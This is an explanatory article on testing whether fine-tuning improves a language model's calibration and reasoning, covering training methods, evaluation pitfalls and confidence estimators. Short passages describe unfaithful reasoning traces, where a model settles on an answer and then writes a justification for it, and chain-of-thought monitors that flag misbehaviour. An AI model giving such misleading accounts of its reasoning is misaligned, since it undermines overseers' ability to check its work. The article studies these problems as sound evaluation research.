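# Measuring whether fine-tuning improves a language model's calibration and reasoning

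## Calibration, reasoning quality and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning is any further training after the model has learned to predict text in general, and most models people use have gone through several rounds of it. Developers often claim that a fine-tuned model reasons better than the model they started from, or that its confidence is a better guide to whether its answers are right. Testing either claim requires defining what should improve, and "reasoning" in particular covers several different things.

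### How a model learns to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that during the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly makes these predictions on a large text collection while an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, which are not necessarily useful answers.

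*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the responses of a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and a fine-tuned model built on it, Tülu 3 405B, to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models correctly named George W. Bush. The base model continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, while Tülu 3 gave Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences.

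Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example responses. The training loss falls as the model puts more probability on each token of the example, so SFT rewards resemblance to the examples and favors true answers only when the writer of the examples supplied them. In the simplest form of distillation, a stronger model writes the examples. The company DeepSeek used distillation to transfer a large model's reasoning patterns to several smaller ones, as it reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

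Preference training rewards responses that people like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model or newly generated responses. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while limiting how far it moves from a fixed reference copy. Both methods reward true answers only insofar as raters prefer them.

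Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for training that rewards a response only if a program verifies that it is correct. This suits mathematics problems with a single final answer, or code that must pass a set of tests.

The common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

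advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek used groups of 16 responses per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and a right response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

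DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct final answers and for following the response format, but the reward did not constrain the reasoning in between. Rewarding correctness alone also gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to ordinary RLVR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

Developers usually apply these methods in sequence. The Tülu 3 models went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and their developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each stage. The model had already been fine-tuned twice before RLVR began, so comparing the final model with the DPO checkpoint measures the effect of RLVR, while comparing it with the base model measures the combined effect of all three stages.

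### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its answer is right. The model may state it in words, or a researcher may compute it from the model's token probabilities. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) uses the usual example of weather forecasting. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast.

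Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a couple choose a date for an outdoor wedding. A forecaster who says 90% before every rainy day and 60% before every dry one is terribly calibrated, since it never rains on the 60% days, yet the couple could plan with complete success once they learned to read 60% as "dry".

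The second forecaster has discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination can depend on when a model gives its confidence. In the mathematics tests of *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 when it gave its confidence before solving the problem and 0.791 when it did so afterwards.

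Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is separate from calibration. A model that gets four questions in ten right and gives each answer a confidence of 0.4 is well calibrated, while one that gets nine in ten right but always gives a confidence of 1.0 is overconfident. Damani and colleagues trained two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several paragraphs. Only the second version's reward included a term for confidence. Their accuracies were 63.0% and 62.1%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

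A change in accuracy can also change a calibration score, even if the model assigns confidence the same way as before. If a model reports 0.9 on every question and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, but its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

### Four questions about reasoning

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, so that a program could tell them apart. Writing a trace can help the model reach its answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a single pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation, whereas writing out intermediate steps lets the model take as many as the problem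 requires.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from iGSM, a synthetic set of school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step and all arithmetic wraps around at 23. Each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, also 21. The task is to find how many organs the marsh has. The trace adds 21 glands and 18 ilea to get 39, which becomes 16 organs per manatee, then multiplies by 21 manatees to get 336, which becomes 14.

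The claim that a fine-tuned model reasons better might mean that its answers are right more often, that its steps are valid, that its answers depend on its steps, or that its skill carries over to new problems. Each meaning needs its own test.

Counting correct answers is the easiest measure, but it shows little about how the model reached them. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a correct answer can come from memorised text, a learned association or a multi-step search.

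A reasoning trace is valid if each step is correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with the other steps. In the manatee problem, a trace could add the number of manatees (21) to the ilea instead of the number of salivary glands (also 21). The arithmetic and the final answer of 14 would still be correct, but the step would make no sense. Puduppully and colleagues found many such cases. They trained models of 124 million parameters only on valid traces, then tested them on problems longer than any in training. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. Because the models were small and the problems artificial, the percentage can't be assumed to hold for large commercial models.

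Correct answers also follow flawed reasoning in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text that checks whether the text supports each step. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model had used a memorised fact that happened to agree with the correct answer, and in others a later step corrected the mistake. Wrong answers can also follow well-structured reasoning. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring the quality of a trace's argument, lists examples, including cases where the model misread the question or picked the wrong option at the end.

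Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what led the model to its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes how a trace can be correct in every step but unfaithful, because the model arrives at an answer first and then writes an explanation for it. A faithful trace can also contain mistaken reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues propose a simple test of whether the answer depends on the steps, which is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes as expected.

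The last question is whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar problems. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen ten thousand. The first model may need multi-step reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. If the test problems were in the training data, a good score may reflect only memorization.

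Accuracy on familiar problems can be misleading. In one experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. The models never produced a valid trace, yet they answered about 82% of problems correctly within the range of lengths seen in training, mostly because short problems dominated that average. On longer problems their accuracy fell to about 17%, close to the 15% that a program would score by always answering zero.

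| Case | Example | A test that misses it | A test that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faulty step | The manatee trace adds the wrong 21 | Checking the final answer | Checking each step against the problem |
| Sound steps, wrong answer | A good derivation ends with the wrong option | Checking only the steps | Checking the final answer |
| Valid steps the model did not use | The model settles on an answer, then writes an explanation | Checking both answer and steps | Changing a step and watching the answer |
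| Skill limited to familiar problems | 82% right at familiar lengths, about 17% on longer problems | Accuracy on familiar problems | Accuracy on new or longer problems |
| Low accuracy, good calibration | Right on 4 of 10 questions, with confidence 0.4 each time | Measuring only calibration | Counting right answers |

### Deferring doubtful cases and reading traces

One practical use of confidence is deciding which cases a person should handle. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the system answers when its confidence reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise defers to a human. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of them wrong, its coverage is 0.6 and its risk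 is 0.05.

Good calibration lets an operator choose the threshold from an acceptable error rate. Discrimination determines how many cases must go to a person to reach that rate. Miscalibration can often be repaired by fitting a correction on separate questions and applying it to every later confidence figure, but a correction that keeps the figures in the same order cannot improve discrimination. Without either property, deferral fails. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an MIT EECS article on the work of Damani and colleagues, points out that a model that claims 95 percent certainty but is right half the time gives users no signal to seek a second opinion.

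People also read traces to check a model's work. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend automated monitors that flag suspicious traces, and report that traces have already helped researchers catch misbehaviour and notice faulty evaluations. Their argument is strongest for hard tasks, where the model needs the trace as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete either way.

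The practice has nevertheless spread to serious investigations. Puduppully and colleagues cite one by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which relied on the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. In experiments by Puduppully's team, the gap between right answers and valid traces widened as problems became less familiar. If that holds for larger models, reviewers would have least reason to trust traces on unfamiliar problems, where checking may matter most.

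### Form and substance change together

Fine-tuning changes both how a model writes and what it can do, and most tests can assess only the writing. In the example of the 2006 president, a grading program that accepts only a short, complete sentence would fail the base model and pass Tülu 3, though both named Bush, so the score would rise with no gain in knowledge. Stated confidence has the same weakness, because a model may learn from examples to write "90% sure" without learning when that figure is appropriate.

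Researchers disagree about how much of fine-tuning's effect is on style and format rather than ability. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the evidence for a similar view of supervised fine-tuning, which is that about a thousand examples can be enough to produce a well-behaved assistant and that the training mostly changes stylistic tokens. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but points to base models that learn through reinforcement learning to write full chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

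DeepSeek's results broadly fit Lambert's side of the dispute. During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the reward gave correctness and format equal weight, so some of the rise may come from better-formatted answers, and the two scores alone don't measure how much.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's responses more appealing while making its answers less accurate. At the DPO stage, Tülu 3 405B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, rose from 30.4% to 49.8%, while its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 63.4% to 59.9%.

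An evaluator also can't simply remove the style and measure what remains. R1-Zero's traces grew much longer during training, which is a noticeable change of style, but the extra tokens also gave the model room for more intermediate steps. Cutting the traces back to their old length would therefore remove some of the computation along with the style.

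## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

A before-and-after comparison gives the original and fine-tuned models the same questions and attributes the difference in score to fine-tuning. This is justified only if nothing else that affects the score differs between the two tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined these other differences by varying the test settings for nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024 (30 questions), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH-500 (500). They then re-tested a larger group of published models under one standard set-up, and several reported gains mostly disappeared.

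### The starting model and other controls

As with Tülu 3, the right baseline is the checkpoint from which the training run began. DeepScaleR's developers, for example, trained their mathematics model by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small distilled model that DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, R1-Distill-1.5B 28.7% and the Qwen model 11.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore added 8.3 points. Using the Qwen model as the baseline would give a gain of 25.7 points, which would also include the effects of distillation and of the Qwen model's shorter token limit.

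The word "base" can be misleading, because researchers often use it for whatever model a run started from, even one that had already been fine-tuned. It can mislead even when the model has only been pretrained. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) points out that Qwen2.5 base models saw so much synthetic data in pretraining that they already follow instructions and show reflective behaviour. A researcher who looks for self-checking only after reinforcement learning may credit the training with behaviour the model already had.

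Comparing only the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning shows that the score changed, but not why. Testing checkpoints saved during training helps, since a jump in the first few steps may mean that the model has mostly learned the answer format. A second training run with a different random seed shows whether the gain recurs, which repeated tests of one trained model can't show.

Another control keeps the data but changes the training method, for example by replacing correct rewards with random ones. In an example that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu describe from the paper *Spurious Rewards*, RLVR with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 28.8 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Only about 7 points of the gain depended on rewarding the right answers. Spurious rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so this control has to use the same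 starting model as the main run.

Alternatives that don't require the new training are also worth testing. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a different way of sampling from a base model matched GRPO's single-attempt performance on mathematics, coding and science tests. The developer's own fine-tuned version is another useful comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that three reinforcement-learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

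### Prompts and chat templates

A chat template is a fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's reply. Most fine-tuned models were trained with one, but base models differ in whether it helps them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions better with a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 models did best with none. Testing a Qwen base model with the fine-tuned model's template can therefore lower the starting score and create a false gain. Testing both models without a template can understate the gain, since the instruction-tuned models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested lost accuracy without one.

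Giving both models the same prompt is not always a fair test. An evaluator can use questions kept out of the test to choose the best prompt for each model, then run both models with both prompts to see how much the choice matters. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used a similar design with six pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They tested the base model without a template, then the instruction-tuned model without and with one. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, and adding the template raised it by another 1.1 but made calibration worse.

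Small differences in the test can also change scores. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested DeepSeek's distilled models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The models scored highest when the correct option always came first, and most changes to the order of the options or the position of the correct one shifted scores by more than 5 points. Switching between versions of the AIME questions that treat diagrams differently shifted scores by up to 3.9 points. A developer who copies the starting model's score from another paper can therefore report a gain of several points that training didn't cause.

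### Answer extraction

A grading program has to find the final answer in a model's output and decide whether it matches the correct one. A strict program may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. Suppose the starting model solves 60% of the problems, but the program fails to recognise 15% of its correct answers. Its score will be 51%. Training that teaches only the expected format will raise the score to 60%, even though the model solves no more problems than before. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a program that recognises equivalent expressions.

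Base models pose a further problem because their output may not be an attempt to answer the question. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that gave a wrong option and then explained, as a teacher might, why it was wrong. A program that reads only the first letter would record that option as the model's answer.

Missing answers should be counted separately. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on factual questions. The instruction-tuned model gave no extractable answer to 2,492 questions, while the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave none to only 76. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracies were 17.4% and 17.5%, so the distilled model could have scored higher overall just by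 attempting more questions.

### Temperature and token limits

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the program always picks the most probable one. In experiments by Hochlehnert and colleagues, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens, moved it by up to 8. Tuning these settings only for the trained model would therefore create a false gain. Hochlehnert's team recommend tuning them separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. The tuning should use questions outside the test set, because otherwise the settings are fitted to the test. Higher temperatures generally gave better accuracy but more variation between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) nevertheless advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise.

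The token limit is the longest response the evaluator allows. If a trace reaches the limit, the response stops before the final answer and counts as wrong. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens, the starting model often needs 6,000, and training shortens its traces to 3,000. The score will rise because more responses finish, even if the starting model could have solved the same problems under a higher limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed published evaluations with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and found that lower limits hurt the performance of both R1-Distill-1.5B and DeepScaleR.

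A generous token limit prevents most truncation, and counting the responses that reach the limit shows whether any remains. Even under the same limit, a model may use more computation after fine-tuning, perhaps three times as many tokens as before, so the comparison should include average response length alongside the score.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test sets

A newer edition of the same test can show whether a gain carries over. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on AIME 2025. OpenThinker, trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, improved from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. They interpret this pattern as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits to existing benchmarks, although test questions seen in training could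 also contribute.

The paper also concludes that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning, but its comparison can't settle that because the training data differed along with the method. OpenThinker was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, while LIMR was not. AIME 2025 is still a mathematics test, so a claim that a model reasons better in general needs at least one test from another subject.

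### Which published gains shrank

The table gives AIME 2024 scores for R1-Distill-1.5B and three models trained from it with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues collected the published scores for the three trained models, and Zhu and colleagues collected the published score for R1-Distill-1.5B.

| Model | Published score | Re-measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Re-measured by Tu and colleagues |
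|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.9% | 28.7% | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Open-RS3's gain of almost 18 points shrank to 1 point. More than half of DeepScaleR's gain remained, and Hochlehnert's team considered it the only model in this group with robust, significant improvements across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning worked better on Qwen base models. Its gains there were significant, though usually smaller than those from Alibaba's own instruction tuning.

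Re-measuring can also raise a score. Tu's team measured 85.7% on AMC 2023 for an Nvidia model with a published score of 79.3%. They warn that some published figures used a different metric or number of samples, so the differences show how sensitive scores are to the way a model is tested, not how far each developer overstated a gain.

Chandak and his co-authors checked the starting models' scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers. Most reported a much lower score for the starting model than it got in its developer's evaluation or on a standardised test. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. They suspect the low scores came from wrong formats, poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and short token limits.

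*Spurious Rewards* reported a score of about 49% on MATH-500 for its starting model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From the higher baseline, the 21.4-point gain with random rewards would be about 6 points if the trained model's score stayed the same in the better set-up, though that score might also rise. The audit compared published numbers without re-running the trained models, so it shows that the evidence for the gains is weak, but it can't show that there were no gains.

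### Sampling noise and paired comparison

Even with identical settings, a model's score changes from run to run because it samples tokens randomly. Zhu and colleagues ran AIME 2024 dozens of times with the same set-up, and single runs scored from 20.0% (6 correct answers) to 43.3% (13). Averages over 64 runs were far steadier, and R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 31.2% in both sets of runs. Hochlehnert's team recommend at least ten runs on a test this small. They also found that averages can depend on the machine, with differences of up to 8 points between computer clusters.

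Averaging also makes small gains easier to detect. Averages of ten runs vary less than single runs, so a gain between averages can be real even if it falls within the spread of single runs of the starting model, as the re-measured gains do in one chart by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Based on their figures, DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.6 points due to random token choices, so those choices alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

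However many times a model answers the same 30 questions, a different 30 might give a different result. If a model has accuracy p on n questions and answers each once, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 points on 30 questions and 2.2 on 500. Repeated answers to one question don't count as new questions. If an evaluator collects 64 answers to each of 30 questions and treats all 1,920 as independent, the standard error appears to be 1.1 points. But if the model always solves half of the questions and always fails the other half, the true standard error is still about 9 points. The evaluator can correct this by averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the error from the 30 averages. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that standard errors calculated with this grouping can be more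 than three times as large as those calculated without it.

A before-and-after comparison has an advantage here, because both models answer the same questions. Suppose the starting model gets 300 of 500 right. After training, 45 questions are newly right and 25 newly wrong, so the total is 320 and the gain is 4 points. With b questions newly right and c newly wrong:

standard error of the gain = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n)

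This gives a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 7.3. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error is about 3.1 and the interval runs from about −2 to 10, which includes zero gain. Pairing helps because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting the results question by question removes much of that shared difficulty. If each model answers each question several times, the evaluator subtracts the two models' average scores for each question. Calibration scores also have sampling errors.

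An evaluator can test the whole procedure by running it on two sets of answers from the same model, a check that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. Because the true difference is zero, a procedure that often finds a significant gain must be underestimating the noise.

### Settings to report

Hochlehnert, Zhu and Tu's teams each propose reporting standards. Together with the controls above, they lead to this list of what a report must state before a reader can judge its result:

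- the exact checkpoints compared, and what fine-tuning the starting model had already received
- the number of training runs, and how the developers chose the checkpoint they tested
- the full prompt and chat template for each model, including any worked examples
- the name, version and size of each test set, and the order of the options in multiple-choice questions
- the method of answer extraction, and the share of outputs from each model without a readable answer
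- the temperature and top-p for each model, and how the evaluator chose them
- the token limit, the average response length, and the share of responses that reached the limit
- the number of answers per question, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several attempts
- the evaluation software and hardware
- the paired gain with its standard error, and preferably every output from both models

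## Getting a confidence figure from the model

Comparing calibration requires a confidence figure for every answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways to get one. Eleven use only the text that the model writes, while the other sixteen need values from inside the model, such as token probabilities, which open models provide and some commercial services return on request.

The methods can give very different confidence figures for the same answer. Suppose an evaluator asks a model which city a little-known painter died in, and the model reasons for several paragraphs before it answers "Paris". The figures for this example are invented to show what each method measures.

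### Reading token probabilities

The cheapest method takes the probability that the model gave to its answer while writing it. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, define confidence this way for questions with a fixed set of options:

confidence = P(answer token | the question and everything written before the answer)

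The method replaces longer options with letters, so the answer is always one token. It needs token probabilities but no extra run of the model. In the example, the token "Paris" has a probability of 0.99.

If an answer has several tokens, their probabilities have to be combined into one figure. Suppose the model writes "She died in Paris" as four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact sentence. The product shrinks as sentences get longer, and doubt about wording lowers it even when the model has no doubt about the answer. The 0.5, for example, may only mean that the model could have begun with "The painter". The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product, corrects for length and gives 0.77, but doubt about wording still lowers it.

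The text before the answer also affects the confidence figure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took short answers from five open instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and recomputed the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer and also asked for a probability. The ranking of the answers changed too, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, mostly because of the wording of the instruction. None of these models reasoned before answering.

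### Asking the model

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is right. In the version in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the evaluator gives the model the question and the model's own full response and asks it to judge the answer true or false, with the letter A standing for true. The evaluator requests the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, finds the one for A and converts it to a probability. This requires one more short request and access to token probabilities. In the example, P(True) is 0.90.

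A stated percentage needs only text. The same paper's prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100 in a fixed format, and a program divides the score by 100. The model in the example writes 95. A written figure hides how close the model came to writing a different one, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes a mixed method. It supplies the opening "0." and reads the probability of each digit d that could follow:

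confidence = sum over the ten digits of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Adding 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the digit 9, 0.2 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the confidence is 0.89. This version also needs token probabilities.

The model can also express its confidence as a phrase. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that gives the model a list of phrases with a number for each, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07), so a program can convert the model's phrase into a figure.

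Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute, but the figure may be missing or unreliable. In a test with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a program could read a stated figure for only 3 of 50 AIME questions. When Kim and Kang gave their models answers to rate, a correct answer got on average only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with the standard one raised confidence by 0.114. Presenting an answer as the model's own can also raise the figure. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that asking for confidence can change the trace and lead to lower accuracy or overconfidence in mathematics. Asking in a separate step, after the answer is complete, avoids changing the trace.

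### Counting agreement among samples

Agreement, or self-consistency, also needs only text. The evaluator runs the same question several times at a temperature above zero, groups the answers that mean the same thing and takes the largest group's share:

agreement = samples in the largest group / all samples

Answers that are letters or numbers are easy to group. Free-text answers need a program or a second model to group "Paris" with "the French capital". In the example, 7 of 10 samples give Paris, 2 Lyon and 1 Marseille, so agreement is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.14. Agreement also depends on the temperature, since near zero almost every sample would be identical. A model that makes the same mistake in every sample will have an agreement of 1.00.

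The main drawback is the compute required, because every sample from a reasoning model is a full trace. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra samples help, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. It compared agreement, stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, and an equal mix of the two. On mathematics with two samples, AUROC was about 0.71 for agreement, 0.73 for stated confidence and 0.84 for the mix. With eight samples, agreement alone reached 0.79 and stated confidence alone reached 0.81, both still below the two-sample mix. The mix also did best on science and humanities questions, but by a smaller margin. For the Paris answer, if all seven samples state 95%, the mix gives (0.70 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.83.

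### Training a separate estimator

An evaluator can also train a second, smaller model to predict whether an answer is right. One kind, called a probe, reads the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The evaluator collects answers from the model, grades them, trains the probe to tell right from wrong and applies it to new answers. For example, the probe might give the Paris answer 0.62, meaning it estimates a 62% chance that the answer is right. Another kind reads only the text of the trace, so it works without access to the model's internals. Both kinds need a large set of graded answers for training, but little computation per question afterwards.

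| Method | Access | Work beyond the first answer | Figure for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token, after the trace | Token probabilities | None | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean over the answer sentence | Token probabilities | None | 0.77 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short request | 0.90 |
| Stated percentage | Text | One short request at most | 0.95 |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text | Nine more traces | 0.70 |
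| Trained probe | Hidden states | Grading and training beforehand | 0.62 |

A system that defers to a person when confidence is below 0.8 would answer this question with three of the methods and defer with the other three. It takes many graded questions to show which figure is best, and the answer-token method has a particular weakness when tested that way.

### Why the answer token fails after a trace

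A reasoning model's trace usually states the answer before the model writes its final answer. The final token then repeats a conclusion already in the text, so its probability is high whether or not the conclusion is right. For example, if the trace ends with "so she must have died in Paris", "Paris" is almost certain to be the answer, even if the reasoning confuses her with another painter.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning of their own. They drew 64 samples per question at temperature 1 on two tasks: answering common-sense questions from CommonsenseQA and labelling texts safe or unsafe for content moderation. Across models and tasks, 94.6% to 99.9% of the samples had an answer-token probability above 0.99. They report that this happened whether the answer was right or wrong. The published percentages combine right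 and wrong answers, but the smallest model gets only about two thirds of CommonsenseQA's test questions right. If it did about as well on the sampled questions, around 30% of its samples were wrong answers with a probability above 0.99.

A second experiment shows that the certainty comes from the trace. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's trace with one that came from a different question in the same set and ended in a different answer. The model switched to the inserted trace's answer in 92% to 100% of cases and again gave it a probability close to 1, although a trace about another question should have left it unsure. They conclude that the final token only extracts the answer already reached in the trace, and that its probability measures how clearly the trace points to an answer.

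Basic probability theory explains what is missing. The model's overall probability for an answer is an average over all the traces it might have written:

P(answer | question) = sum over traces of P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

The answer-token reading is the last factor for the one trace the model wrote. If that factor is always close to 1 or 0, the overall probability is the share of traces that end in the answer, which agreement among samples estimates. The 0.99 and the 0.70 in the example are compatible because a trace that leads to Paris makes that answer nearly certain, but only about seven in ten traces lead there.

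The diagnosis covers one model family and tasks with a few fixed options. It also doesn't apply to a model that answers without a reasoning trace. Such a model doesn't choose an option until the answer token, so that token's probability can still reflect uncertainty.

### A benchmark of estimators for reasoning models

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten estimators on 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. The estimators were trained on 10,000 questions and tested on questions from six other datasets covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. Each estimator gave one probability that the final answer was right. The table shows AUROC, where higher is better, and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence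 and accuracy, where lower is better.

| Estimator | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Full text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Full text, plus its division into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Hidden states, linked in order | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | Hidden states, linked in order | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| TLCC-CONV | Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
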